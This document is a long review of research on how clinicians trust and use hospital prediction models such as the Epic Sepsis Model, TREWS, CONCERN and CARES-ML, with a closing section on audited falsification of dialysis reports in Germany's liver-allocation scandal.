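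As an invented example, suppose explainability had a coefficient of 0.6 points on the rating scale and stated accuracy had one of 0.1 points. A tool that would otherwise score 3 would score 3.6 if it explained its output, but 3.1 if it had a higher stated accuracy.

Such a low figure for accuracy would not prove that clinicians disregard it, because its meaning depends on how far apart the stated accuracies were. A rise from 90% to 91% should barely change anyone's trust, but a rise from 80% to 95% cuts the errors from 20 in every 100 cases to 5, and a clinician who hardly responded to that would be ignoring a fourfold difference. Respondents might also put little faith in a percentage they couldn't check. In several of the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, staff said they come to trust a model over time as they see it work well, which they can't do in a vignette.

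Clinicians tend to say that accuracy and testing matter most to their trust in a model. *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, a qualitative study, found that accuracy and reliability were the core conditions of trust. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trust, though they still wanted explanations.

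Vignette ratings are probably a better guide than direct answers to what shapes a clinician's first impression of a tool, but they involve none of the risk of a real decision. A doctor who acts on an alert may give fluid to a patient whose heart can't cope with it, and has to answer for the result. Rating a tool 4 instead of 3 has no such consequences. General ratings of a tool also can't show whether clinicians would follow its good advice and reject its bad advice, because these vignettes contain no advice to judge.

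Some things that may raise clinicians' trust in a model are poor reasons to trust it. *Perceptions of health care perceptions regarding trust in medical artificial intelligence*, a survey from late 2024, used four clinical scenarios to ask 165 health professionals and students in Spain about their trust in AI. Most reported low or moderate familiarity with technology, and the study concludes that raising familiarity is essential for building trust. Familiarity can make a tool easier to use, but it doesn't make the predictions right. A hospital might win trust for a bad model by making it look like the record system that staff already know. Agreement among colleagues would be a better reason for trust, as long as they form their views separately. If they have all seen the same risk score, their agreement may mostly reflect that score.

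Clinicians don't always rate a less explainable tool as less trustworthy. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians were split between three vignettes. They rated a triage tool as less explainable (3.92) than the other two (4.47 and 4.54), but their ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly. With so few people, the study could have detected only fairly large differences.

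### When clinicians want an explanation

Clinicians seem to want explanations mostly when a model's prediction surprises them. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. Each used a mock-up showing three hypothetical patients at low, medium and high risk of viral failure, in which treatment no longer keeps the virus suppressed. One participant would open the explanation if the model predicted high risk but they felt the risk was moderate, and probably wouldn't if the two matched.

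Checking explanations only after disagreeing with the model saves time, but it misses cases in which the clinician and the model make the same mistake. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia in an 85-year-old who really has heart failure, and a model like the age-biased one in Jabbour's experiment also predicts pneumonia. Because the prediction matches the diagnosis the doctor suspected, the doctor doesn't open the heat map, which highlights the collar bones.

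Van Dort and colleagues found something similar across hospitals. In nine of the 16 studies, staff wanted explanations to validate the output, and they tended to accept reasons that fitted what they already knew. In one of the studies, developers hoped that explanations would reveal new knowledge, while clinicians used them to confirm existing knowledge. In another, physicians who could not follow the rationale went back to their own assessment. Relying on familiar reasons protects patients from nonsensical advice, but it also leads clinicians to reject advice that is right for an unfamiliar reason. This matters because finding patterns that clinicians miss is part of the case for using a model at all.

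A display of uncertainty could prompt clinicians to check a prediction even when they agree with the model. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) tested such a display with five of the nine psychologists on the screening team at a Danish online clinic. Their model uses questionnaire answers to predict which of four treatments a patient needs: for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. It makes each prediction 100 times, each time with a random 5% of the network switched off. The screen shows the spread of the results as a shape, which is narrow when the results are mostly similar.

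The psychologists valued this because they expect some patients to be ambiguous. One of the invented patients had both low mood and a strong fear of being judged, so either depression or social phobia could have been the main problem. The psychologists also liked seeing the evidence against a prediction next to the evidence for it. However, a model can still be wrong when the spread is narrow.

Even so, the psychologists would trust the model only for low-risk work, such as sorting patients before an interview, and only if the system also flagged suicide risk. They wanted ongoing data on its performance.

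In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses working in intensive care in Australia about a prototype that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Six of the 14 said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or decision is. One nurse thought advice about allocating a bed needs less explaining than a diagnosis of pneumonia that could be confused with another lung disease.

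Rahman and colleagues also report that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff, who can rely on experience. This is plausible, but only two of the 14 raised it, and the supporting quote comes from a senior nurse talking about juniors. If this is true, the clinicians who most need explanations may also be the least able to notice faulty ones, since faulty explanations affected junior clinicians most in the insulin experiment.

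### Conflicting reasons and fading interest

In the Australian interviews, researchers also tested how clinicians react when two explanation methods disagree. Two of them, Brankovic and Cook, had earlier measured how often this happens in hospital records. For one patient, the first method's top factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the second method's three factors did. For another patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

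Participants were not very concerned by this, as long as the alert itself was accurate. Several pointed out that doctors often reach the same conclusion from different evidence. Twelve said they would treat an alert and its reasons as a prompt to review the patient in light of everything else they knew.

This tolerance is only partly reassuring, because the researchers had chosen cases in which the model was right. On a ward, nobody knows whether the model is right when an alert appears, and conflicting reasons might be one of the few signs that something is wrong. The interviews can't show whether clinicians would be equally relaxed about conflicting reasons for a false alarm.

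This study is best known for claiming that explanations matter most at first and less as clinicians get used to a tool. Early on, an explanation helps a nurse decide whether the tool looks useful. Later, the nurse can judge it by how often its alerts have been right. In Lee and See's terms, the basis of trust would move from process to performance.

It would be sensible for clinicians' needs to change as they use a model, and 11 of the 14 participants said that trust grows with repeated use and consistent results. But the study did not follow clinicians over time, so it only shows how they expected their needs to change. Each participant gave one interview of about an hour, using a desktop prototype. None had experience of AI-based decision support; eleven had used simpler computer tools and three had used only paper charts.

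The Danish study describes a similar sequence. The psychologists first asked why they should use the model, then tried to make sense of it, considered whether to rely on it, and finally decided where they would use it. The interview guide followed nearly the same steps, from general attitudes to the screen and then to trust, so the questions may partly explain the order.

A model can get worse after staff have come to trust it, for instance because the mix of patients changes. If clinicians have stopped reading the model's explanations by then, they would have to notice the decline from outcomes, and the doctors in Vinas's experiments were bad at this even with immediate feedback.

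### Wanting to know what to do

Clinicians who ask for an explanation rarely want a description of the algorithm. A participant in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of chest X-ray tools, said that radiologists don't need a full account of how a tool works, but "need to know why it flags something". Others want to know what to do next. One of the HIV clinicians, who could already judge a patient's risk from the viral load, said, "I need something to intervene on."

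*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) reports the same preference in the Netherlands, based on a reanalysis of 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their normal work, while the experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. Developers who respond to requests for transparency with more technical detail may therefore be providing information that few clinicians asked for.

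The Dutch clinicians also relied largely on institutions for trust and accountability rather than checking each model themselves. Yet they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors, so it is doubtful whether their confidence in institutions was well placed.

In eight of the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, staff wanted information they could act on, such as which of the listed factors a treatment could change. One clinician dismissed a history of high blood pressure as a reason because nobody can do anything about it. Ten of the 14 Australian participants likewise preferred trends in vital signs to routine facts such as length of stay. Brankovic and colleagues had found that such administrative facts were often the main reason in SHAP explanations.

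Clinicians who use a model's explanation to decide what to act on may mistake an attribution for a cause. One HIV clinician imagined a patient with a 67% chance of viral failure, 15% of it due to homelessness, and said that a social worker could then try to find housing. Another would fix transport first if it accounted for half of the risk. Housing and transport may well help these patients, but the shares don't measure how far the risk would fall if someone found the patient a home.

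Van Dort and colleagues note that most of the models and explanations were not designed to suggest next steps. A hospital could meet the demand for next steps more safely by linking alerts to treatment guidelines, which come from trials and clinical experience, than by letting staff assume that the factor with the longest bar on a chart is the one to treat.

The HIV clinicians' other main request was for information on housing, money, insurance and family support, which the mock-up lacked. They said these often decide whether a patient keeps taking the medication. Losing a home, like the professor's broken leg, could justify overriding a score that leaves it out.

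### Where reports and behaviour conflict

In interviews and surveys, clinicians fairly consistently say they value explanations. The evidence that explanations raise their trust is more mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies that measured this effect. Five found that explanations increased trust, two found that they could raise or lower it depending on their form, and three found no clear effect. The later review by Jackson and colleagues was less favourable, with as many studies reporting a decrease in trust as no effect.

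Some of the five positive results are only limited evidence that explanations increase trust. In one study, 70% of pathology professionals agreed that explanations had increased their trust, which is again a self-assessment. In the largest, a study of 295 Taiwanese physicians, those who found AI's results explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. But a doctor who likes AI might rate it as both clear and trustworthy, even if the explanations had no effect on trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged all ten studies to have at least a moderate risk of bias, and the samples ranged from two physicians to 295.

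They conclude that explanations should be clear enough to prevent blind distrust and disclose enough about the model's limits to prevent blind trust. None of the ten studies examined how much trust would be appropriate.

In two of the studies, clinicians' attitudes did not match their behaviour, and a hospital that relied on a trust questionnaire would have drawn the wrong conclusion from either. Naiseh and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation with 41 practitioners making decisions about chemotherapy. The explanations made practitioners more inclined to accept the recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, marks on X-rays had no meaningful effect on trust, but doctors who were not radiologists diagnosed more accurately with them.

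Clinicians also misjudge which features help them. A participant in the chest X-ray study said, "Heatmap and confidence levels are most useful," but the heat maps in Jabbour's experiment did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. In the Imperial simulation, doctors' ratings of each explanation's usefulness did not match how much they had looked at it. Naiseh's group watched 16 physicians and pharmacists who generally favoured explanations but often skipped them or used them only to confirm a first judgment.

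People can report much more reliably on whether they can read a screen. Four of the five studies in Van Dort's review that described using SHAP found that clinicians had trouble with the plots or values, and one participant objected that they were not a mathematician. Staff preferred simple bar charts and whole-number percentages, because a risk of 58.6% suggests a precision that the model may not have. The HIV clinicians could not tell when events had happened, because the mock-up numbered the visits instead of dating them.

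Interviews can also expose misunderstandings that a questionnaire would miss, because a doctor can report complete trust in a tool and complete understanding of it, yet still misuse it. One tool in the review scored the severity of COVID-19 from a chest X-ray and displayed the score beside the patient's vital signs and blood tests. Physicians wrongly assumed that the score was also based on those results. A doctor who believed this might ignore a worrying blood test, thinking that the score already reflected it.

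Clinicians are also the best source on what would make them refuse to use a model, such as too many clicks or an alert that interrupts urgent work. At Emory, 91% of respondents rated it highly important that a tool not disrupt their workflow, the highest share for any of the six practical features listed. But most clinicians in these studies were judging mock-ups and prototypes. Only four of the 16 studies in Van Dort's review covered systems already in use, where staff could describe alerts about their own patients.

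## What happened when hospitals put prediction models into use

In 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. At five hospitals that used another sepsis model, TREWS, clinicians entered a response to 89% of alerts. Both models use the same kind of electronic record. The difference could come from the models' accuracy, how hospitals introduced them, or what each hospital counted as a response.

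### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model was a logistic regression, the same type of formula as the invented example but with more inputs. It gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 15 minutes.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients in 2021. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study from Houston, cites a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% for admitted patients. This means the model missed two in three patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

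One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise because of that suspicion. The 2026 commentary cites a test in which the model's success rate fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures appear to be AUCs, in which case 53% is barely better than chance. Even an accurate explanation would have given the doctor no new information if it listed the antibiotic order as the main reason for an alert.

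The 13% acknowledgement rate is hard to interpret because it doesn't show whether staff responded to the correct alerts. Suppose that 12 of every 100 alerts are correct and staff respond to 13. If those 13 include all 12 real cases, staff are relying on the model almost perfectly. If they choose the 13 at random, they will respond to only one or two of the real cases.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which combines many decision trees and is meant to correct the first version's faults. A hospital can retrain it on data from its own past patients before switching it on, which is a form of model steering done by the institution rather than by individual clinicians. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

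*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. The data covered 227,091 hospital visits, about 3% of which involved sepsis. For each health system, the researchers found the score threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

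| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts to check for each case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The new version did better than the old one on every measure at all four sites. But the same score meant different things at different sites. A score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan's threshold but not at the other three. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

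The model also scores better when researchers judge it by whole hospital stays than by individual alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another 2026 test of the new version, reported an AUC of 0.86 for hospital stays but only 0.62 for single predictions. In an analysis by stay, one high score before sepsis begins can count as a success, even if it came days earlier. A nurse has to deal with each alert when it arrives, and in that study there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first. This would greatly reduce the number of alerts, Wong and colleagues found, but it would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

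Even these accuracy figures depend partly on what clinicians do. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if there were signs of organ failure and staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. Patients with untreated sepsis would not count as cases. The sepsis rate did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that the alerts' effect on the count was small.

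Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version reduced deaths. They found that it ranks patients better than the old version, which is a reason to switch but not evidence that either version helps patients.

### TREWS and the work of introducing it

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, using five years of data from three hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a 285-bed community hospital that replaced an older rule-based sepsis alert with TREWS. The old alert had irritated staff by firing repeatedly for patients they had already assessed. At other hospitals, fewer than 20% of patients who met similar rules had sepsis.

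When TREWS raises an alert, a page in the patient's record lists the measurements that the model used and puts a star beside the most important ones. To choose them, the software replaces one value at a time with the population average and calculates how much the predicted risk changes. In the invented model, this would change the 38% risk by about 20 percentage points for lactate, 18 for heart rate and 9 for age. Unlike SHAP values, these changes add up to more than the 32-point difference between this patient's risk and the average patient's. Staff see the stars but not the size of each change, so the page at least doesn't suggest that each measurement accounts for an exact share of the difference.

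The doctor can then confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. Staff could also have the alert's sensitivity adjusted to suit their unit and its patients. The model learns from clinicians' behaviour over time, so a doctor who dismisses an alert overrides the model for one patient and may eventually change its predictions for others.

Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 sepsis alerts during 469,419 patient visits, or about seven for every 100 visits. Its sensitivity was 82%. Clinicians responded to 53% of alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% overall. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so the response rate shows how often they considered the alerts, whether or not they agreed.

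The stars seem to have contributed little to this. None of the 13 physicians and seven nurses interviewed at the community hospital fully understood the model, and some thought it checked fixed thresholds, as the old alert had. They did not expect knowing the logic behind a particular alert to change their decisions, and they had little time to look at which measurements mattered most.

The clinicians learned to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients and by hearing colleagues and department heads recommend it. Some wanted to read about how its developers had tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know "whether that group looks like the patients that I'm treating". A list of starred measurements doesn't show how well the model works for local patients.

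The hospital had also worked hard to introduce the system. For about four months, it ran only in the emergency department while the development team checked it and refined the model and the workflow. The team attended staff meetings, found clinicians to support the project and added a button for questions. Nurses had their own assessment section on the TREWS page, and emergency nurses used the alerts to have some patients seen by a doctor sooner.

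After early feedback from clinicians, the developers changed TREWS to raise an alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This shortened the warning time somewhat, but it gave doctors something to check at the bedside. The change made TREWS more like a diagnostic tool, and probably easier to trust than a system that warns about patients who still look well.

These interviews give a plausible account of how reliance developed, but the 20 clinicians had all used TREWS for at least six months and had agreed to talk about it. The researchers acknowledge that such a positive reception may be unusual. Their listed affiliations include the company Bayesian Health.

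The evidence on patient outcomes comes mainly from an observational study of more than 590,000 visits. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when the alert went unaddressed. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that the system got antibiotics to patients 1.85 hours sooner.

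The mortality comparison is between quick and slow responses to TREWS alerts, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the system. Patients whose alerts went unanswered may have had confusing symptoms or been on an understaffed ward, and either could raise their risk of dying. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but the records often don't show how busy a nurse was when an alert came.

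Few randomised trials have tested sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, only three of which measured effects on real care. One of the three was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but faster treatment does not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

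### CONCERN and the nurse's suspicion

The deterioration system that Schwartz and colleagues studied in 2022 was CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses. Like the first Epic model, it relies partly on what clinicians already suspect, but CONCERN was designed to do this. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check vital signs more often and write more comments, and CONCERN uses these patterns to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate. Doctors can therefore learn about nurses' suspicions from CONCERN, whereas the first Epic model's predictions often reflected suspicions the doctors already had.

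CONCERN shows a green, yellow or red circle beside each name on the patient list. Clicking the circle opens a screen with the relative importance of five kinds of evidence: the content of nursing notes, how often nurses write them, how often they take vital signs, how often they comment on those signs, and how they give medication. The screen also shows the relevant entries from the patient's record and how the prediction has changed during the stay. CONCERN doesn't recommend a particular action, so there is no simple way to count how often staff follow it.

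Schwartz and colleagues interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant who had used CONCERN for one to six months. The clinicians mostly judged its accuracy by whether the colour it displayed matched their own impression of the patient. This is a weak test, especially for nurses, because the colour partly reflects their own behaviour. A worried nurse who takes vital signs more often may turn the circle red and then take that as confirmation that the worry was justified.

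Many of the clinicians wanted to know the one value that had turned a patient yellow or red. A model that combines many signals may have no such value. But some explanations did help people spot possible faults. One nurse doubted that the frequency of notes meant much, because she wrote one at the end of every shift whatever had happened. A physician recalled a patient who had turned yellow because staff were documenting a lot for other reasons. Knowing what kind of data a model uses can help a clinician discount a particular warning, which is consistent with the debugging argument.

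Clinicians could not adjust the CONCERN score directly, but some nurses said that they had changed their charting, or would change it, so that the score's colour matched their own view of the patient. One tried to include things that she thought the score used, then wondered whether she was putting them in the wrong boxes. Even if such entries were accurate, the model's predictions could become less reliable if many nurses charted this way, because the model learned from notes that weren't written to influence it.

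Unlike most systems of this kind, CONCERN has been through a large randomised trial. It covered more than 60,000 stays at four hospitals and assigned whole units, rather than individual patients, to CONCERN or usual care. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* reports that the CONCERN group had a 35.6% lower risk of death, 11.2% shorter stays and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. Unexpected transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely.

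The figure for deaths comes from a hazard ratio of 0.644, which compares the rate of death at any given moment among patients still in hospital. This is relative, so the number of lives saved depends on how many patients would otherwise have died. If the rate were 2 deaths per 1,000 patient-days under usual care, it would be about 1.3 with CONCERN.

CONCERN may have helped patients partly by increasing transfers to intensive care. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the system detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods, which would give staff time to move a patient before a crisis. A follow-up analysis of 1,013 stays with unexpected transfers found lower mortality among patients from units using CONCERN than among those from usual-care units.

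That follow-up is weaker evidence than the main trial because it covers only patients transferred to intensive care. Suppose usual-care units transfer 100 patients, of whom 30 die. CONCERN units transfer 100 similar patients, of whom 30 also die, plus 25 who are less ill, of whom 2 die. Mortality among transferred patients falls from 30% to about 26%, even if the system has saved nobody. The main trial avoids this problem because it compares all patients in the two groups, including those who never went to intensive care.

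Another follow-up analysis covered 54 patients who later developed sepsis. Those who moved to intensive care sooner after their CONCERN score rose were less likely to die, and everyone who moved more than 36 hours afterwards died. This is too few patients to establish 36 hours as a deadline. The trial also did not randomise how quickly staff responded, so patients who moved late may have differed in other ways.

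The trial gives good reason to think that showing CONCERN to staff reduced deaths. It tested the coloured circle, the explanation screen and the training together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Some of the clinicians Schwartz and colleagues interviewed understood the system poorly, partly because the pandemic had limited in-person training. Clinicians may therefore not have needed to understand the system in detail for patients to benefit, but this is uncertain because the study interviewed only 17 people, early in the system's use.

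### CARES-ML at Singapore General Hospital

Singapore General Hospital has used CARES-ML routinely since 2023. The model predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days of an operation or need more than 24 hours in intensive care. It uses data from the electronic record, including the patient's medical history, test results and physical status classification, a clinician's grading of general health before surgery.

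When Singapore General Hospital introduced its surgery risk tool, the hospital's *SGH deploys prediction-based AI tool to better assess patient’s surgery risk* (2023) reported that the tool was over 90% accurate in testing. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tool predicts a rare outcome. If 2% of patients had the outcome, a program that predicted that nobody would have it would be 98% accurate.

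Thai (2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and other clinicians who had used CARES-ML at the hospital's Pre-Admission Center, where staff assess patients before surgery. They thought it could help with ambiguous cases but added little in routine ones. They trusted it less because they could not see clearly which inputs it used and because there was little evidence at the time about its effect on patients.

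Staff also weren't sure what to do with a score. The hospital had suggested that the tool might help them decide how much care a patient needed or whether to postpone surgery, but they found the instructions unclear and the output too general to add much to their own judgment. One reason they found it of little help may be that the model uses a clinician's grading of the patient as an input, so its score partly repeats a judgment staff have already made.

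Participants described using the tool more to follow procedure than to care for patients. Computer logs can therefore be a poor measure of reliance, because a nurse may open a risk score for every patient and never base a decision on it.

Better explanations might have helped with the opaque inputs, but not with most of the other complaints. Training was inconsistent, the information was scattered across the screen, and it was unclear who was responsible for acting on the result. Professional hierarchy made this worse, because a nurse who understands why a patient has a high score can still do little if only a surgeon or anaesthetist can change the plan.

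A randomised trial could show whether the tool improves care despite these problems. SingHealth's *Impact of Machine Learning-based Clinician Decision Support Algorithms in Perioperative Care* describes a planned trial at the hospital in which care teams would see the CARES risk level for half of the surgical patients. In February 2026, more than two and a half years after the tool came into use, the registry still listed the trial as not yet enrolling.

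### Who opens the explanation

Some computer logs record when clinicians open an explanation, which is more direct evidence of use than asking whether they like having one. Researchers on the CONCERN trial counted how often staff opened the warning system's detailed screen. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* reports that the number of openings did not differ significantly by patients' sex, race, ethnicity or primary language, but the reduction in deaths was larger among patients whose primary language was not English (hazard ratio 0.419).

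There was no clear sign that staff opened the explanation screen more often for the patients who benefited most. We might expect them to have done so if the screen were the main source of the benefit, although a count of openings can't show whether it was more useful for some patients than for others. The coloured circle may have mattered more for patients who found it harder to describe their symptoms to staff, but this is only a guess from one subgroup.

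Opening the screen is also an ambiguous sign of reliance. A doctor may open it because the prediction looks wrong, because the patient looks ill, or by accident. Another may leave it closed because the circle alone was enough reason to go to the bedside. To connect the explanation to a decision, a log would need to record what the clinician planned beforehand, what they saw, what they then did and whether the prediction was right. The TREWS log records whether clinicians confirmed or dismissed an alert, but it doesn't distinguish a dismissal after a glance at the stars from one after a bedside examination.

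Even a complete log could make a useless explanation look effective. In the invented example below, the explanation has no effect, but staff open it more often and treat patients faster when they have time.

| Staffing | Explanation | Alerts | Treated within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Opened | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Good | Not opened | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Poor | Opened | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Poor | Not opened | 400 | 160 (40%) |

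Over all 1,000 alerts, staff treated 72% of patients within an hour when they had opened the explanation and 48% when they had not. This difference disappears when comparing shifts with similar staffing, so the totals don't show that explanations speed up treatment. Researchers can make that comparison only if somebody recorded the staffing. A clinician's private worry about a patient, which logs don't record, could produce the same pattern.

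### Too many things change at once

Comparisons between hospitals have a similar problem. TREWS differed from the alert it replaced in its accuracy, display, training and how it fitted into nurses' work, and it had a development team on hand to answer questions. The 2026 commentary attributes much of its success to the clinicians who helped design it, but acknowledges that the contrast with Epic has no single cause. Accuracy alone might explain much of the difference, because staff who find sepsis in 38% of the alerts they check have more reason to check the next one than staff who find it in 12%.

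The switch between Epic's two versions came closer to isolating the effect of accuracy. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the new model replaced the old one in triggering alerts, but the clinical workflow stayed the same. If the researchers had also compared how often staff responded before and after the switch, they could have estimated how much a more accurate model increases reliance when the workflow stays the same, though other changes at the hospitals over those months could have affected the result.

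*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a Korean trial in which four hospitals introduced a warning system at different times over the 12 months to March 2026, so that researchers could compare care before and after each hospital started using it. The hospitals did not have to change how staff worked or assign anyone to review the alerts. A clear benefit would therefore suggest that predictions can help without a redesigned workflow. If there is no benefit, the model may still have been accurate, and staff may not have acted on its alerts. The researchers expect to submit the first results for publication in 2027.

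None of these comparisons isolates the effect of explanations. A hospital could measure it by giving every ward the same model, alerts and training, and choosing at random which wards also see the reasons for each prediction. Jabbour's experiment did much the same with vignettes. A trial on real wards would have to be very large, because explanations might change few decisions. If staff opened the explanation for one alert in ten, and it changed half of those decisions, only 5% of decisions overall would change, and some of those changes could be for the worse.

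## Recorded cases of altered patient data and their effect on risk scores

Studies of prediction models in hospitals mostly assume that the recorded data are correct. The best evidence on the effects of false data comes from liver transplantation, where a short formula largely determines who gets a donor liver. German auditors have checked the values hospitals reported for this formula against patients' original files.

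The formula is called MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, and it predicts whether a patient will die within 90 days without a transplant. The original version is

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin is a pigment that builds up when the liver fails, and creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Both are in milligrams per decilitre. The INR measures how slowly the blood clots.

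### How one false report changes the score

Dialysis cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. It also removes creatinine, so a blood test taken afterwards makes the kidneys look healthier than they are. *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics* gives the rule that corrects for this. If a patient has had at least two dialysis sessions in the past week, or 24 hours of continuous dialysis, the MELD formula uses a creatinine of 4.0 regardless of the laboratory result.

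Suppose a patient has a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.2, and has never had dialysis.

| Part of the formula | True report | False report of dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| INR | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Creatinine | 1.74 | 13.27 |
| Constant | 6.43 | 6.43 |
| MELD score | 17 | 28 |

The false report adds about 11.5 points without anyone changing a blood test result. A patient with healthy kidneys would gain about 13.3 points, because the formula treats any creatinine below 1 as 1.

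*BGH 5 StR 20/16* (2017), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, puts the risk of death within three months at 1% for a MELD score of 6 and 98% for a score of 40. It also describes how Eurotransplant, the foundation that allocates organs in Germany and seven other countries, gives priority to emergencies and a few other groups, and then goes by the score. Eurotransplant must offer the liver to the patient with the higher score even if a patient with a lower one clearly needs it more. A doctor who thinks MELD underrates a patient cannot override it as they could a sepsis alert, so the data are the main thing the doctor can still influence.

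The MELD score can also vary a good deal when nobody has altered the data. Experts told the German courts that differences between laboratories' INR results shifted the score by three to five points on average, and by up to 12 in extreme cases. A four-point gap arises, for example, when one laboratory reports an INR of 1.5 and another about 2.1. The score also tends to underestimate how ill women and bedridden patients are, because they have less muscle and therefore produce less creatinine.

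Since July 2023, the United States has used MELD 3.0, which adds sodium, albumin (a blood protein) and the patient's sex to the formula used during the scandal, and caps creatinine at 3.0. If the patient above had normal albumin, a false report of dialysis would still add about ten points to their score. Germany revised its rules for the calculated score in September 2023.

### False dialysis reports in Germany

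Germany's organ transplant scandal became public in 2012, after an anonymous caller told the country's organ donation foundation about illicit practices at the university hospital in Göttingen. In *A revealing scandal*, Rehsmann (2023) reports that investigators found falsified records in 75% of the Göttingen cases they examined. Staff had reported dialysis that never happened. They had also added to the waiting list patients whose tumours exceeded the permitted limits or who had not abstained from alcohol for the required six months.

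Auditors then visited all 24 German liver transplant programmes and read the files of 1,180 patients. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Überprüfung der Transplantationszentren in Deutschland durch die Prüfungskommission* (2014), a government answer to members of parliament, describes their method. Eurotransplant gave the auditors a list of patients whom hospitals had reported as on dialysis, and marked those with normal creatinine. At each hospital, the auditors looked for dialysis logs or bills to see whether the treatment had taken place. If it had, they checked whether the patient had needed it.

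This worked because a real dialysis session leaves records in several places. Someone who made up a session on a form would also have to fake the machine log and the invoice.

The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported 79 violations in Göttingen, 76 in Leipzig, 38 in Munich and 25 in Münster. The Münster hospital rejected 16 of the allegations because it considered the rules unclear. Part of the dispute was over whether treatment with machines that support a failing liver counts as dialysis. The auditors accepted such treatment as a reason for a higher score only if the patient's kidneys were also impaired. They later admitted they had wrongly cleared a similar treatment in Munich, so even specialists with the full file could disagree about whether a report was false.

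The first full round of audits also covered heart and lung transplants. *Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin* (Verrel, 2020) summarises the results for 61 programmes and 2,153 transplants, mostly from before the scandal became public. The auditors judged that there were systematic violations in 14 programmes (23%) and almost 19% of the cases. They treated isolated slips, such as two swapped digits in a laboratory value, separately.

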